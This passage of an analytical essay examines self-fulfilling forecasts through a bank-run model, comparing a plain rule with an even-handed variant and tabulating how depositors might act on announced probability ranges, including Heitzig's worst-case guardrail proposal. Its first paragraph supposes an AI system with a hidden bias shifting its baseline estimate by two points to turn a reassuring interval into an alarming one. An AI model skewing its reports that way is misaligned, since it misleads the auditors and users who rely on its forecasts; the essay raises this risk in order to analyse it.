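Under the plain rule, much of the choice depends on the baseline. Raising the baseline from 0.39 to 0.41 replaces a fairly reassuring interval with an alarming one, so a system with a hidden bias could switch the interval by shifting its estimate just two percentage points. An auditor would need about 2,400 banks without forecasts to measure a baseline near 0.4 with a standard error of one percentage point. The baseline also reflects what depositors expect of one another when there is no forecast, so the interval depends on past events much as a learned forecast does.

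The even-handed variant avoids this problem, but someone still has to decide to use it, which Heitzig acknowledges is "a real modelling decision". The variant also requires knowing how people would react to announcements that nobody has made, which is as hard for this oracle as for the Scaffold.

The plain rule does better with the moving number. If the number is equally likely to go either way without a forecast, the rule reports 1/2 every day, and the number doesn't drift. The even-handed variant would report 1/4 to 3/4.

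Publishing a range also affects the outcome, because readers still have to decide what to do. The table shows what happens to the bank if all depositors act on the bottom, midpoint or top of the range.

| Announced range | Act on lowest | Act on midpoint | Act on highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.188 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.512 | 0.671 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.456 | 0.8 |

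An announced range of 0.1 to 0.3 is useful because the chance of failure stays below 30% however depositors interpret it. A range of 0.1 to 0.8 gives them little information, and depositors who plan for the worst outcome will cause it. Heitzig recommends this kind of caution for guardrails, which would act on the highest probability of harm in a range. That makes sense for a program deciding whether to block an action, but if every depositor does it, 80% of the banks fail. A depositor who sees the wide range therefore has to guess how the others will interpret it, which is the same coordination game she faced before the oracle answered.
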